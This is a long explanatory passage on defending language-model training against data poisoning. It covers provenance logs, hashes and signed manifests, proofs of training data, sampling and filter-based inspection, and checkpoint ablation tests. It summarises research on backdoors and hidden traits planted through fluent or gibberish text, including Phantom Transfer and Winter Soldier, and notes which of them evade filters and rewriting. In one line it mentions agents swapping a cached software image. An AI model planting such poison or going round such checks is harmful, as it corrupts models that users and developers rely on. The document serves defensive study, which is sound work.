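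However, a model that rewrites text adds its own influence. A developer who wants to remove traces of a suspect generator would do better to rewrite its text with an unrelated model than with another copy of the generator. The developer can also question a generator at length before using it, which is impossible with the anonymous author of a web page. Logging the seed, prompt and generator version for every document lets the developer later find and replace everything a compromised generator wrote.

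## Recording where data came from and proving it was not changed

A log of where every document came from helps a developer only if nobody can secretly change the log or the documents. Software companies have long had tools for preventing this, and the same tools work on training text, but they cannot show whether the text was sound when it was first logged.

### Integrity, authenticity and provenance

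A file has integrity if nobody has changed it since some reference point, such as its delivery. It is authentic if it came from the supplier whose name is on it. Its provenance is the record of where it came from and what people and programs have done to it since then.

A dataset can have some of these properties without the others. For example, exercises that arrive unchanged from a vendor's genuine account have integrity and authenticity, but their provenance is poor if there is no record that contractors drafted half of them with an unknown model. Banerjee and Aarne use "integrity" more broadly, to include freedom from poisoning. The narrower sense, that the data is unchanged, is more useful here because a developer can check it by calculation.

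### Following the running example from vendor to training job

Suppose the vendor in the running example delivers its 10 million documents in 1,000 files of 10,000 documents each.

The vendor first computes a cryptographic hash of each file. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. Changing one letter of the file gives an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If someone later replaces 250 documents at random with poisoned ones, about 221 of the 1,000 hashes will change, and one mismatch is enough to show that the data was changed.

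Hashes can't expose tampering if the attacker can also edit the list of hashes. The vendor therefore signs a manifest that lists every file with its size, version and hash. A digital signature is a number that the vendor computes from the manifest with a private key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, but nobody can produce it without the private one. If an engineer without the private key altered both a file and its entry in the manifest, the signature check would fail.

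Anyone who stole the private key could make altered data look authentic, much as the LiteLLM attackers did with a maintainer's credentials. Vendors can reduce this risk by keeping the key in a hardware device that signs files but never reveals the key.

On receiving the files, the developer enters the manifest in a log that people can add to but not rewrite. Each entry is hashed together with the hash of the entry before it,

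*hashₙ = H(entryₙ, hashₙ₋₁)*

where H is the hash function. Editing an old entry changes its hash and every later one. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so someone outside the team needs to keep a copy of the latest hash. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) suggests entering the hashes of training datasets before training starts, which would stop anyone from putting a cleaner dataset in the records afterwards.

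The developer also needs the log because its own processing changes the data. Filtering the text and splitting it into tokens creates new files that no longer match the vendor's manifest. For each operation, the developer logs the hashes of the input, the version of the code and the hashes of the output, so that a second person can rerun the operation and compare the results. If the vendor has also hashed every document, filters that only remove documents are simpler to check, because the hash of every remaining document should be on the vendor's list. For 10 million documents, that list takes about 320 megabytes. Rewriting text with a model is harder to check, because the model may word it differently each time.

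Next, a second person has to approve the training mixture and any change to it. An engineer who raised a dataset's repetitions from two to four would double the model's exposure to any poison in it without changing any hash. A reviewer can ask why one dataset now makes up 40% of the phase. This check fails if the two are colluding or if the reviewer approves without looking.

Finally, the training job hashes the data as it reads it and counts how often it reads each file. The developer then compares the hashes with the approved manifest and the counts with the approved mixture. Checking files only on arrival would miss changes made between the check and the training run. If someone swapped a dataset in a cache, as OpenAI's agents did with a software image in July, a job that loads files by name would load the substitute, but its hash would not match the manifest.

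An attacker who controls the program that reads the data could make it report the expected hashes, so the records have to cover software too. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed statements that list the training code, settings and software environment along with the version and hash of each dataset. The signature ties each statement to the hash of the finished model file, so nobody can attach the statement to a different model.

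| Alteration | First step that exposes it |
|---|---|
| A contractor plants a claim while writing | None |
| A vendor's administrator edits approved documents before the vendor signs | None at the developer |
| Someone swaps a file on the hosting platform | File hash |
| A data engineer alters stored files and their entries in the manifest | Signature |
| Someone exempts the dataset from a filter | Log, if a reviewer reads it |
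| An engineer doubles the repetitions | Second person's approval |
| The training job reads a substitute from a cache | Hash at reading |
| A thief signs altered files with the vendor's key | None, unless the vendor notices a manifest it did not issue |

The system protects data only after it is signed, so the vendor should sign it as early as possible. If each contractor signed a document when submitting it, the records would also expose later edits made inside the vendor's platform.

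### The recommendations in *AI Integrity*

Banerjee and Aarne recommend most of these steps, including write-once storage, approval of dataset changes by several people, periodic re-hashing and a log of every transformation. They also recommend keeping copies in different places, so that damage to one copy does not destroy the evidence. For web text, they want developers to record a stable address and the time of download. For synthetic text, they want a record of which model generated each sample, because the text itself may show no sign of a subliminal trait it carries.

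They advise extra scrutiny of data from outside vendors. They do not settle how a vendor could convince a customer that its data is sound, and they call for research on records of who handled the data and on cryptographic guarantees.

Filters also need protection from attackers who study or replace them. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing knowledge of the filters among several teams, though they acknowledge that this lowers productivity and gives more power to the few people who know the whole system. They also suggest planting known malicious samples to check whether the filters still catch them. This is an easy way to discover that someone has disabled a filter, as long as the developer keeps the test samples out of the training job.

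Banerjee and Aarne also recommend auditing the content of the data, using filters that remove poison, methods for detecting messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to the training documents that caused it. They consider all of these methods underdeveloped. They see targeted retrieval as one of the more tractable problems. Here, a defender already knows which behaviour to worry about, such as writing insecure code, and searches for the documents responsible. Provenance records would make such a search more valuable, because the defender could use them to trace a bad document to its supplier and to every other model trained on the same file.

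Many of these measures slow engineers down, which Banerjee and Aarne see as a barrier to adoption.

### What developers track today

Forethought's research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026) distinguishes three levels of security at AI companies. Under Plan A, a company tracks all its training data in a tamper-proof way, prevents anyone from swapping a widely deployed model for another, and audits its trained models for hidden behaviour. Under Plan B, it does all of this except track the data. Under Plan C, it only audits the models.

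Tracking all the training data makes an attacker's task much harder, because any poison then has to sit in files that staff can search before training and examine again afterwards. Without such records, an attacker with enough access can give the training job text that appears in no official dataset, and auditors have only the model to study.

The note's author expects Plan B to be inadequate in the long run, but would still put about 55% of additional research effort into it and 40% into Plan A. The author thinks companies are likely to be using Plan B if superhuman AI arrives within the next few years, but would probably build full tracking if they had more time.

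The author suspects that frontier companies are at Plan C, but gives no evidence and describes the note as rough. The companies have published little that would confirm or refute this guess. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not released a manifest or log that outsiders could check against a finished model, so their customers cannot tell whether they track every file internally.

### Proof of training data

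Internal records convince only people who trust the developer's staff and computers. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a stronger kind of evidence called a proof of training data, a procedure for convincing an outside verifier that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights. In the paper's version, the developer hands over the data, the code and the checkpoints saved during training, and the verifier looks for inconsistencies among them.

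One such sign comes from memorisation. A model usually does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on text it has never seen. For a given document, Choi and colleagues measure this as

*memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the document*

In experiments with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, this value was highest on average at the checkpoint saved right after the model trained on the text. A developer who invented a checkpoint, or skipped much of the claimed data, would not get this pattern. Testing 1% of the data took about 1.3% of the computation used in the original run.

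A dishonest developer might instead try to construct a harmless dataset that fits the real checkpoints. To prevent this, the procedure derives the order of the training data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing a single character would then change the order, so it would no longer match the checkpoints.

The method has serious gaps for late-stage poisoning. The verifier can test only documents the developer has declared, so the memorisation test misses secret additions. Retraining a segment can reveal large additions, such as an extra 5% of text from another source, but Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. The memorisation signal also seemed weaker near the end of training, as the learning rate shrank, which fits the AdamW explanation.

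Retraining a segment is also inexact. Computers round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and graphics processors differ in the order they use. A verifier therefore has to accept small differences in the weights, and the effect of a few extra documents could be too small to distinguish from them.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed this uncertainty in *OPEN-1B*. Their team at the company Gensyn trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens and fixed the order of every calculation and document, so anyone can replay a training step on ordinary hardware and check that the result matches to the last bit. They released the training data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and the tools for the check. Replaying the whole run on one machine is not feasible, so they propose that many volunteers each verify a few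 steps.

Training this way cost about five times as much as a well-optimised run on the same hardware. Open-1B also used a single mixture throughout, so it does not demonstrate the method on a separate late-stage dataset. Developers usually could not publish all the data if it included licensed archives or vendor-made exercises, which are among the sources outsiders would most want to check.

Exact replay takes fewer resources if the verifier uses the same type of hardware as the developer. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) studies the case where a customer pays another company to fine-tune a model. The company seals its training records before it learns which steps the customer will check. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 training steps, the researchers planted three violations, and a random audit caught one of them after replaying 34 steps. Recording the run in a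 replayable form made training 13% to 50% slower. These results are from fine-tuning with a small set of added weights, and the slowdown could be greater for pretraining on thousands of processors.

Xia and colleagues also tried using unusual values in the company's own reports to choose suspicious steps to audit. In audits designed to find altered learning rates, this took 49% less time than choosing steps at random in one setting and 67% less in another. In a setting where the company had skipped updates, it took 38% longer than random choice because the skipped steps did not look unusual.

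A developer could use random replay to check its own late phase. In the running example, the phase takes about 25,000 steps of 4 million tokens each. If an attacker had fed the training job 250 undeclared documents, each shown twice, about 500 steps would be affected. Checkpoints every 100 steps would divide the phase into 250 segments, with an average of two affected steps in each. A random segment would have a 13.5% chance of containing no affected steps, so replaying two segments, or 0.8% of the phase, would miss the attack about 2% of the time. The replay would have to be exact, because one document in a batch of 4,000 changes the weights very little.

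A developer can use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that training was computed correctly without revealing the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving each fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens takes about 17 seconds when only a small set of added weights is trained. At that speed, proving the 100 billion tokens of the late phase would take about 26 years of computing. Spreading the work over many machines would finish it sooner but not reduce the total computing time, and training all the weights would greatly increase that total.

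Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, call such proofs of full training "prohibitively expensive at Transformer scale", the Transformer being the design behind nearly all language models. They instead prove properties of the finished model, such as its loss on text that an auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The computation needed does not depend on how long the model trained, but the proof contains no information about which data produced the model.

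### What official documents ask for

The most relevant government guidance is *AI Data Security*, published in May 2025 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA wrote it with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems*, 2025). The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) summarises its three main risks as weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift, in which the data a system receives in use gradually becomes different from its training data. The recommended controls include tracking provenance, checking hashes and signing new versions of a dataset. The guidance is not binding, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says only that government agencies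 and operators of critical infrastructure "are encouraged" to review it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also published voluntary guidance on secure development of generative AI in 2024, SP 800-218A. It advises developers to track the provenance of training data where they know it and to check the data for poisoning and tampering before use. Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to go further and set voluntary standards for frontier developers, with three levels of protection. The lowest would defend against about ten skilled attackers with up to $1 million, and the highest against a state that can assign 1,000 people and close to $1 billion to an operation.

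The European Union's AI Act does bind developers. Besides publishing a summary of their training content, most providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers where their data came from and how they curated it, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement but must still publish the summary.

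Neither requirement would reveal a substituted file. In the public summary, developers must describe their data broadly and list major sources, but they need not include hashes. The summary covers all of training, but developers need not state which data came last or how many times the model was trained on it. Neither the summary nor the US guidance treats mid-training as a separate stage. A developer could therefore comply fully without disclosing how much of the data used at the end of training came from one vendor.

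### When a genuine supplier signs altered data

If the vendor in the running example adds the 250 poisoned documents itself, then hashes and signs the files, all the hashes will match and the signature will be genuine. An exact replay of the training run would reproduce the poisoned model, because the model did train on the declared data. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude this case from their audit. Donaghy and colleagues likewise say that their method does not remove biases, although publishing the data allows others to look for them.

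*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) shows how a supplier can change a model through its own authentic data. The purpose here is defensible, since the owner of a dataset wants to be able to prove that another company trained a model on it. The owner chooses a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, and adds specially made text to the dataset. A model trained on the dataset learns to give the response to the prompt, even though the secret sequence appears nowhere in the training text. This works because the added text produces gradients similar in direction to those the secret sequence would produce.

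To test a suspect model, the owner enters the secret prompt and counts how many tokens of the response are among the model's likeliest predictions. If the model never trained on the dataset, each token has a chance of

*ℓ / V*

where ℓ is the number of top predictions that the owner looks at and V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. With 20 predictions and the vocabulary of 49,136 tokens used in the experiments, that chance is about 0.04%. Five correct tokens in a row would occur by luck about once in 10¹⁷ attempts.

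The team trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 5 or 10 billion tokens, of which less than 0.005% came from the added text. In the largest model, the test result had a probability below 10⁻⁵⁵ of arising by chance, and standard benchmarks showed no significant loss of ability. In one experiment with the 360-million-parameter model, the method still worked at 0.001%, or about 50,000 tokens. The poisoned documents in the running example supply ten times as many tokens over both passes, but only half that share of the late phase. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether the number of tokens or their share matters more, so it is unclear whether the method would work in that example.

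Their secret was harmless, and they did not study whether it survives post-training. The owner also needs to know the model's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and roughly how the model is built. The added text looks like gibberish, and a standard quality classifier rejected all of it, so the content filters many developers already use would probably have stopped this version. Such filters would be much less likely to reject clear, accurate text that a supplier wrote to favour its own products.

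Signed records still help against a dishonest supplier, because the supplier cannot later deny having delivered the text. Once somebody discovers the poison, the developer can identify every model that trained on those files and recheck everything else the supplier sent. The risk of being identified may deter a supplier, but only if it thinks someone is likely to find the poison.

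## Inspecting a dataset before training

Records and signatures cannot expose poisoned text that a supplier delivered and signed, so someone has to find it by inspecting the data. This is easier with a curated dataset than with the open web, because the dataset is small enough that people could read a useful part of it.

### How many documents people would have to read

Suppose k of the N documents in a dataset are poisoned. A document picked at random is clean with probability 1 − k/N, so n random documents are all clean with probability (1 − k/N)ⁿ. The chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned document is therefore

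*1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ*

In the running example, 250 of the 10 million documents are poisoned, so a random sample of 10,000 has about a 22% chance of containing at least one. Raising that chance to 95% takes a sample of about 120,000. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance requires a sample of 3N/k documents, where N is the number of documents in the dataset and k is the number that are poisoned.

| Collection | Poisoned documents | Sample for a 95% chance | Reading time at 3 minutes each |
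|---|---|---|---|
| Curated dataset, 10 million documents | 250 | 120,000 | 6,000 hours |
| Main phase, 900 million web pages | 250 | 10.8 million | 540,000 hours |
| Curated dataset, 10 million documents | 500,000 | 60 | 3 hours |

A large developer could afford to have a team of 30 read the 120,000 documents, which would take about five weeks. The web sample would be bigger than the entire curated dataset. The last row uses roughly the number of documents that Hu and colleagues needed to plant a malicious command in an agent, and one person could read that sample in an afternoon.

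Readers also have to recognise the poison. If they spot each poisoned document with probability r, then k in the formula becomes r × k. Readers who recognise one in ten would need to read 1.2 million documents for the same 95% chance, and readers who recognise none could read all 10 million without detecting the poison.

Finding one poisoned document leaves 249 in the dataset, but it gives the developer a reason to check everything else from the same source.

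### Copies, rare strings and improbable text

A program can check every document, so it is limited only by how well it can distinguish poisoned documents from clean ones. The detection rate is the share of poisoned documents it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean documents it flags. If the two rates are equal, deleting the flagged documents works no better than deleting the same number at random.

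Removing duplicates stops an attacker who reuses the same text. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that opponents of AI run on websites to waste crawlers' time or feed them bad data. One home-made tool served a few pages under many addresses, so its 179 captures in the public archive Common Crawl contained only 55 distinct documents. Another, Poison Fountain, writes new text or code for every request, so all 14 of its captures were different. Removing duplicates also had no effect on the comments that Graf and colleagues inserted into web pages.

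A search for rare strings compares how often each word appears in the suspect dataset and in a trusted one. Draganov and colleagues tried this on an older backdoor dataset whose trigger was a made-up word, and the search flagged every poisoned example and no clean ones. It flagged nothing in a set of poisoned examples about Israeli dishes, even with a clean version of the data for comparison.

Perplexity filters discard text that a language model finds hard to predict. This works against gibberish, but it can discard clean text while keeping fluent poison. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) poisoned data for three tasks: answering multiple-choice questions, judging the sentiment of tweets, and answering sensitive but harmless requests. At a false-alarm rate of up to 5%, the filter caught 2.8% of the poison in the multiple-choice task and none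 in the other two. In all three, the poisoned text was typically more predictable than the clean text. Wu and colleagues suggest that flagging unusually predictable text might help, but in a curated dataset that could remove a lot of plain, well-edited prose.

A related method trains a model on the suspect data and discards the examples with the highest loss, on the theory that a model learns poisoned examples more slowly than clean ones. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes a test on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned to make the model refuse certain requests. Discarding half the data removed 48% of the poison, about as much as discarding half at random would. The paper attributes this to the model's existing ability to refuse, which made the poisoned examples easy to learn. Wu and colleagues got an even worse result, because after two passes over the data their poisoned answers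 nearly always had lower loss than the clean ones.

General anomaly detectors have also done poorly on fluent text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested detectors on 100 poisoned examples hidden among 5,040 harmless ones about mathematics. Most of the settings tested found none of the poisoned examples, and the best one missed more than half.

Filters can do much better on multimodal data, such as images with captions. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports a filter that caught at least 90% of the poison in each of 19 poisoned multimodal datasets. Three earlier filters averaged 47%, 37% and 7%. A filter can check a caption against its image, but a paragraph of text usually comes with nothing similar to check it against.

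### Quality scores

Developers already run quality filters on most web text, and these stop some poison, such as the gibberish-like text that Bouaziz and colleagues added to a dataset. But the filters estimate how much a document resembles good text, so they can miss poison that an attacker has written well.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain and had three people check a sample for false facts, broken logic and misused programming functions. They found at least one such defect in 66.5% of the code documents. The team then ran all the code through the public filtering steps for StarCoder2, a code model. 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. Filtering barely reduced the share of defective documents, which was 65.2% among those that passed.

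For ordinary text, the results depended on the filter and often on superficial features of the text. Three public pipelines kept 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text. Changing only the punctuation in pages of generated nonsense raised the share that one pipeline kept from 16.4% to 91.9%. A classifier trained to recognise educational pages scored Poison Fountain's text slightly above real web text, probably because much of Poison Fountain's text resembles technical documentation.

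Three poisoning attacks from earlier research also passed the pipelines at nearly the same rates as clean versions of the same documents, differing by at most 6.4 percentage points. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not train models on any of this material, so their results do not measure the harm it does.

The team searched 443 million documents in FineWeb, a popular web corpus released for training, and found one page from a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense. Common Crawl had captured 36 of the tool's pages in the period they searched, so FineWeb's filters had removed nearly all of them.

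Graf and colleagues found that 5.5% of pages with their planted comments passed filtering, compared with 7.2% of pages with the original comments. They had a model revise comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve the pass rate. Most of the pages probably failed for reasons unrelated to the comment.

Developers also judge a dataset by whether it raises benchmark scores, but this is no better as a security check. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on poisoned data and tested them on unaltered benchmarks. Scores rose by 2 to 37 points, while the backdoors worked at least 91% of the time. Only 2% to 10% of the examples were poisoned, so the gains presumably came from the clean ones. A developer comparing suppliers by benchmark gain could easily have chosen this data.

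### Review by people and language models

People are good at finding errors when they know the subject and what counts as an error. The three annotators in the Poison Fountain study agreed almost perfectly on which documents were defective, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Six language models given the same instructions agreed with the annotators much less, scoring 0.16 to 0.57.

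Language models can read every document in a dataset, and they detect many known attacks well. Draganov and colleagues asked a small OpenAI model to look for suspicious themes in a sample of 1,000 examples, then check every example for those themes. Without knowing the attack, the model found all the poison in the older backdoor dataset, but it also flagged 7.8% of an ordinary clean dataset, which would be 780,000 documents in the running example.

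The reviewer did much better when told what to look for. It found all the poisoned examples about Israeli dishes, which the word count had missed, with no false alarms. In another test, the researchers gave a larger model the codebook for two attacks that hide answers in innocent wording, such as the name of a flower. For each attack, the model caught all 1,035 poisoned examples and kept all 1,035 clean ones. Developers rarely have that much information before an attack becomes public.

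### Comparing suppliers and annotators

Some poison can be detected only by comparing sets of documents. Suppose 60% of the solutions in a software company's exercises use its own product, and 30% of those in other suppliers' exercises do. Checking about 40 solutions from each side would give the developer an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The developer would still have to decide whether the company was promoting its product or just writing about what it knew.

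Inspection also takes much less reading when the developer has a reason to suspect a particular contractor. Suppose 1,000 contractors wrote 10,000 documents each, and one of them planted all 250 poisoned ones. Reading 120 of that contractor's documents gives a 95% chance of finding poison. Without a suspect, the developer would have to read 120 documents from every contractor, the same 120,000 as before.

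For questions with definite answers, a developer can give the same item to two annotators and investigate any disagreements. This misses errors that both annotators take from the same bad source. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) shows how much independence matters in a test on image labels. It studied an attack that plants a backdoor by changing 3% of the labels and none of the images, and checked whether each image had the same label as the images most similar to it.

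The check was barely better than guessing when it measured similarity with a model trained on the corrupted labels. On one pair of classes, it ranked a wrong label as more suspicious than a correct one 55% of the time, compared with 97% when it used a public model not trained on those labels. By analogy, a developer should not rely on a supplier's own model to review that supplier's text.

### Rewriting the text

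A developer can also have a model rewrite every document, which may destroy poison that no filter has found. Wu and colleagues tested this on four kinds of trigger. Three rewriting models removed every rare string and nearly all the invisible characters, but they almost always kept a trigger that consisted of a topic or the format of the answer choices. Models trained on the rewritten data still had backdoors that worked more than 99% of the time.

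Graf and colleagues found a similar difference within single documents. When they rewrote examples that paired a trigger with a harmful answer, the trigger survived in 6.7% of documents and the harmful content in 70%. Rewriting can therefore turn a backdoor into ordinary bad data, which is easier to notice. But rewriting doesn't flag suspicious documents, so the developer would not learn that a supplier had tried to plant a backdoor.

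### Phantom Transfer

The hardest published test of dataset inspection is the Phantom Transfer attack, which Draganov and colleagues presented in February 2026. They wanted to make models favour one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The poisoned data consisted of short answers to everyday requests, such as converting a temperature or explaining a technical term. A model that favoured the target wrote the answers, and the researchers removed any that referred to the target.

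They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 on this data. Then they asked each model for its favourite religion, president, leader or country in 50 wordings, and counted how often it named the target. The table shows success rates for the data that Gemma 3 generated, averaged over the four models and four targets.

| Defence | Poisoned examples flagged | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
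| None | none | 51% |
| Random removal of a tenth of the data | 10% | 56% |
| Word counts, ordinary reference data | 4.1–5.1% | 52% |
| Word counts, clean version of the same data | 4.3–5.4% | 53% |
| Language-model reviewer, not told of the attack | 0.1–1.2% | 53% |
| Language-model reviewer, told the target and method | 1.4–5.8% | 48% |
| Rewriting every answer | not applicable | 36% |
| Training on clean data instead | not applicable | 0.25% |

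The filters flagged the poisoned examples about as often as they flag clean text. Even the fully informed reviewer removed only a few per cent of the poisoned examples and barely weakened the attack. This test was not entirely independent, because the same model had already screened the examples, using a similar description of the attack, when the researchers made the dataset. A different or stronger reviewer might find more.

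The team tried five further defences on GPT-4.1 mini. Four looked for unusual examples in a numerical representation of the text, and left attack success rates of 30% to 82%. The fifth was a classifier trained on real poisoned examples of all four kinds, which no real defender would have. It stopped the Stalin attack completely, but the other three succeeded 34% to 56% of the time.

The attack did not always work. When GPT-4.1 wrote the pro-Stalin data, none of the four models named Stalin more than 2% of the time, perhaps because GPT-4.1 would not adopt the persona. Results for 30 other public figures varied unpredictably, although larger Gemma models picked up more of the preferences. A backdoor version, in which mentioning Reagan made the model favour Catholicism, survived both rewriting and the informed reviewer. According to the blog post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data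 Poisoning*, however, the researchers could not make a model favour Reagan when the prompt mentioned Catholicism.

It is still unclear what the poison consists of. The researchers write in the post that they cannot point to it in the data even when they know the target. Answers to open-ended requests, such as telling a story, produced much more of the effect than answers to factual questions. Openly biased data that the researchers made by adjusting a model's internal activity worked less well than the subtle data. The examples looked harmless to the researchers, but they did not formally test human reviewers.

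For a late-stage dataset, the most important finding is that the effect tracked the share of poisoned examples more closely than their number. The main experiments used only poisoned examples, and according to the paper, enough trustworthy clean data can weaken the attack. In the running example, a few hundred poisoned documents would probably have no effect. The danger comes from a supplier or generator that produces a whole dataset, though even that would make up only a fifth of the phase. Nobody has tested the attack at that stage of training. If it worked there, sampling documents would not reliably expose it, because a reader could read a poisoned document and see nothing wrong with it.

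### The cost of false alarms

Poison is so rare in the running example that even a good filter would mostly flag clean text. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would flag 225 poisoned documents and 500,000 clean ones. Deleting them all would discard half a billion tokens that the developer had chosen or paid for. The 25 poisoned documents left would probably be too few for the gibberish backdoor, which failed with 100 in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But an attacker who expected the filter could plant 2,500 documents instead of 250, and about 250 would remain after filtering.

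It would be better to use such a filter to choose which documents people read. About one flagged document in 2,200 would be poisoned, compared with one in 40,000 overall, so a sample of 6,700 flagged documents would have a 95% chance of including a poisoned one. Reading that sample would take about 330 hours, compared with 6,000 hours for a random sample with the same chance. This works only if the filter flags poisoned documents at a higher rate than clean ones. With the perplexity filter that Wu and colleagues tested, the flagged documents would contain a smaller share of poisoned documents than a random sample.

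Filters can also remove the text a developer most wants. The pipeline that kept 13.0% of Poison Fountain's text kept only 0.3% of genuine technical documentation from seven open-source projects. A single rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, caused most of the Poison Fountain removals and removed an even larger share of the genuine documentation.

Dey and Islam measured the effect of each defence by retraining a model after applying it. In one case, the strongest published defence stopped the attack by deleting 20% of the images in every class. Their own check deleted only 6%, and the resulting model was more accurate and less vulnerable. On three harder pairs of classes, about a quarter of the attack remained.

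A better detection score did not always produce a safer model, either. On two of the four pairs, a rival method ranked the wrong labels more accurately than their check did, yet on one of these pairs the attack succeeded 2.6 times as often after the rival method was used. Dey and Islam also found that, past a certain point, catching more of the poison stopped reducing the attack's success. Developers therefore need to judge a filter by the model trained on the filtered data, as well as by what the filter removes.

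### Which threats inspection can stop

The premise that poison escapes inspection is true of some attacks and false of others.

| Threat | What inspection can do |
|---|---|
| Many copies of one document | Duplicate removal catches it |
| Gibberish or a rare trigger string | Word counts and quality filters find much of it, and rewriting destroys most of the rest |
| False facts or broken code | Expert readers find it, but quality filters do not |
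| Hundreds of thousands of visibly bad documents | A sample of a few dozen is enough |
| A trigger that is an ordinary topic | Reviewers may notice the bad answers, but not the pattern |
| Accurate text that favours a supplier | Only comparison with other suppliers can reveal it |
| A hidden trait throughout a generator's output | No tested filter reliably finds it |

The attack with the best evidence for working with only 250 documents is also one of the easiest to find, because its documents contain gibberish. Phantom Transfer is nearly invisible but seems to need a large share of the data. If every attack that needs few documents were easy to find, inspection would be a strong defence against outsiders who can add only a few.

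The main exception so far is the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted, since a similarly small dose was enough to shift a model, at least before fine-tuning. The comments they used were fluent and would look to a reader like ordinary car recommendations.

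## Testing the trained model for the effects of one dataset

If poisoned data passes inspection, a developer can still look for its effects in the trained model. This works well for late data because developers save checkpoints throughout training and can compare the model with the one from just before the late phase, which was trained on all the earlier text but not on the curated dataset. If the dataset turns out to be corrupt, the developer can also return to that checkpoint and retrain without the dataset. In the running example, that means repeating 100 billion tokens of training instead of 1 trillion.

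### Comparing models with and without the dataset

The test that needs the least compute is to ask the saved checkpoint and the finished model the same questions, since this takes no extra training. If the checkpoint recommends a supplier's product in 20% of its answers and the finished model does so in 35%, something in the late phase probably caused the increase. But the phase included other datasets and probably made the model better at answering questions in general, so this comparison cannot show that one supplier's dataset was responsible.

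Both versions of the model should go through the same post-training before the test, because some backdoors become much more visible after fine-tuning, including the strongest one in Hu and colleagues' agent study.

The developer can isolate the effects of one dataset through source ablation, which means repeating the last stage of pretraining from the saved checkpoint without that dataset. Other text has to replace the dataset, and the choice of that text affects the result, just as the choice of baseline affects any measurement of slant.

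Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how much more sensitive repeating a training phase is than comparing the model before and after it. They repeated the official mid-training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, on 50 billion tokens with 0.135% of the text replaced. They chose the new documents by coin flip, one from each of 7,814 pairs matched by source, length and difficulty. The official run used the same data in the same order apart from the replaced text, so its model served as the comparison without the new documents.

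Training once on a new document made its tokens about 2.2% more probable on average. That increase is too small to show whether the model trained on any one document. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the withheld documents, the test caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. The effect was much easier to detect across a set of documents. The table gives the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a set.

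| Model used for comparison | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint from before the phase | 87 |
| Official run with the data in another order | 14 |
| Official run with the data in the same order | 13 |

Repeating the phase gave a much more sensitive test than the old checkpoint did, and the repeat could use the data in a different order.

Scientific papers withheld from training also became about 4.3% more probable under the model, apparently because 90% of the inserted text consisted of similar papers. Being in the training data raised a paper's probability by only a further 2.3%. A developer measuring the total effect of a dataset should include its effect on withheld documents. However, because of this effect, a change in how the model handles a subject does not prove that it trained on a particular document about that subject.

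Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of nearly 24,000 training steps kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of training. Comparing checkpoints saved at the same step in both runs could therefore reveal an effect before it fades. The official post-training recipe left 89% of the average remaining effect intact.

### Cheaper repeats

In the running example, each full repeat of the late phase takes 10% of the compute used for the original run. If the phase had ten sources and the developer removed them one at a time, the tests would use as much compute as training the model again. Shorter runs and smaller models need less, assuming compute is proportional to the number of tokens times the number of weights.

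| Test | New training runs | Cost as a share of the original run | Exposures to poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full phase | One, without the dataset | 10% | 500 |
| A tenth of the length, same mixture | Two, with and without | 2% | About 50 |
| A model a tenth of the size, full phase | Two, with and without | 2%, plus 9% once to train it up to the late phase | 500 |

The cheaper tests need two new runs because the original model is not comparable with a shorter run or a smaller model.

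A short run could easily miss a backdoor. Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, so 50 exposures would probably not reveal a backdoor that works after the full phase. A slant that depends on the share of the data would be more likely to appear, because the short run uses the same data mixture as the full phase.

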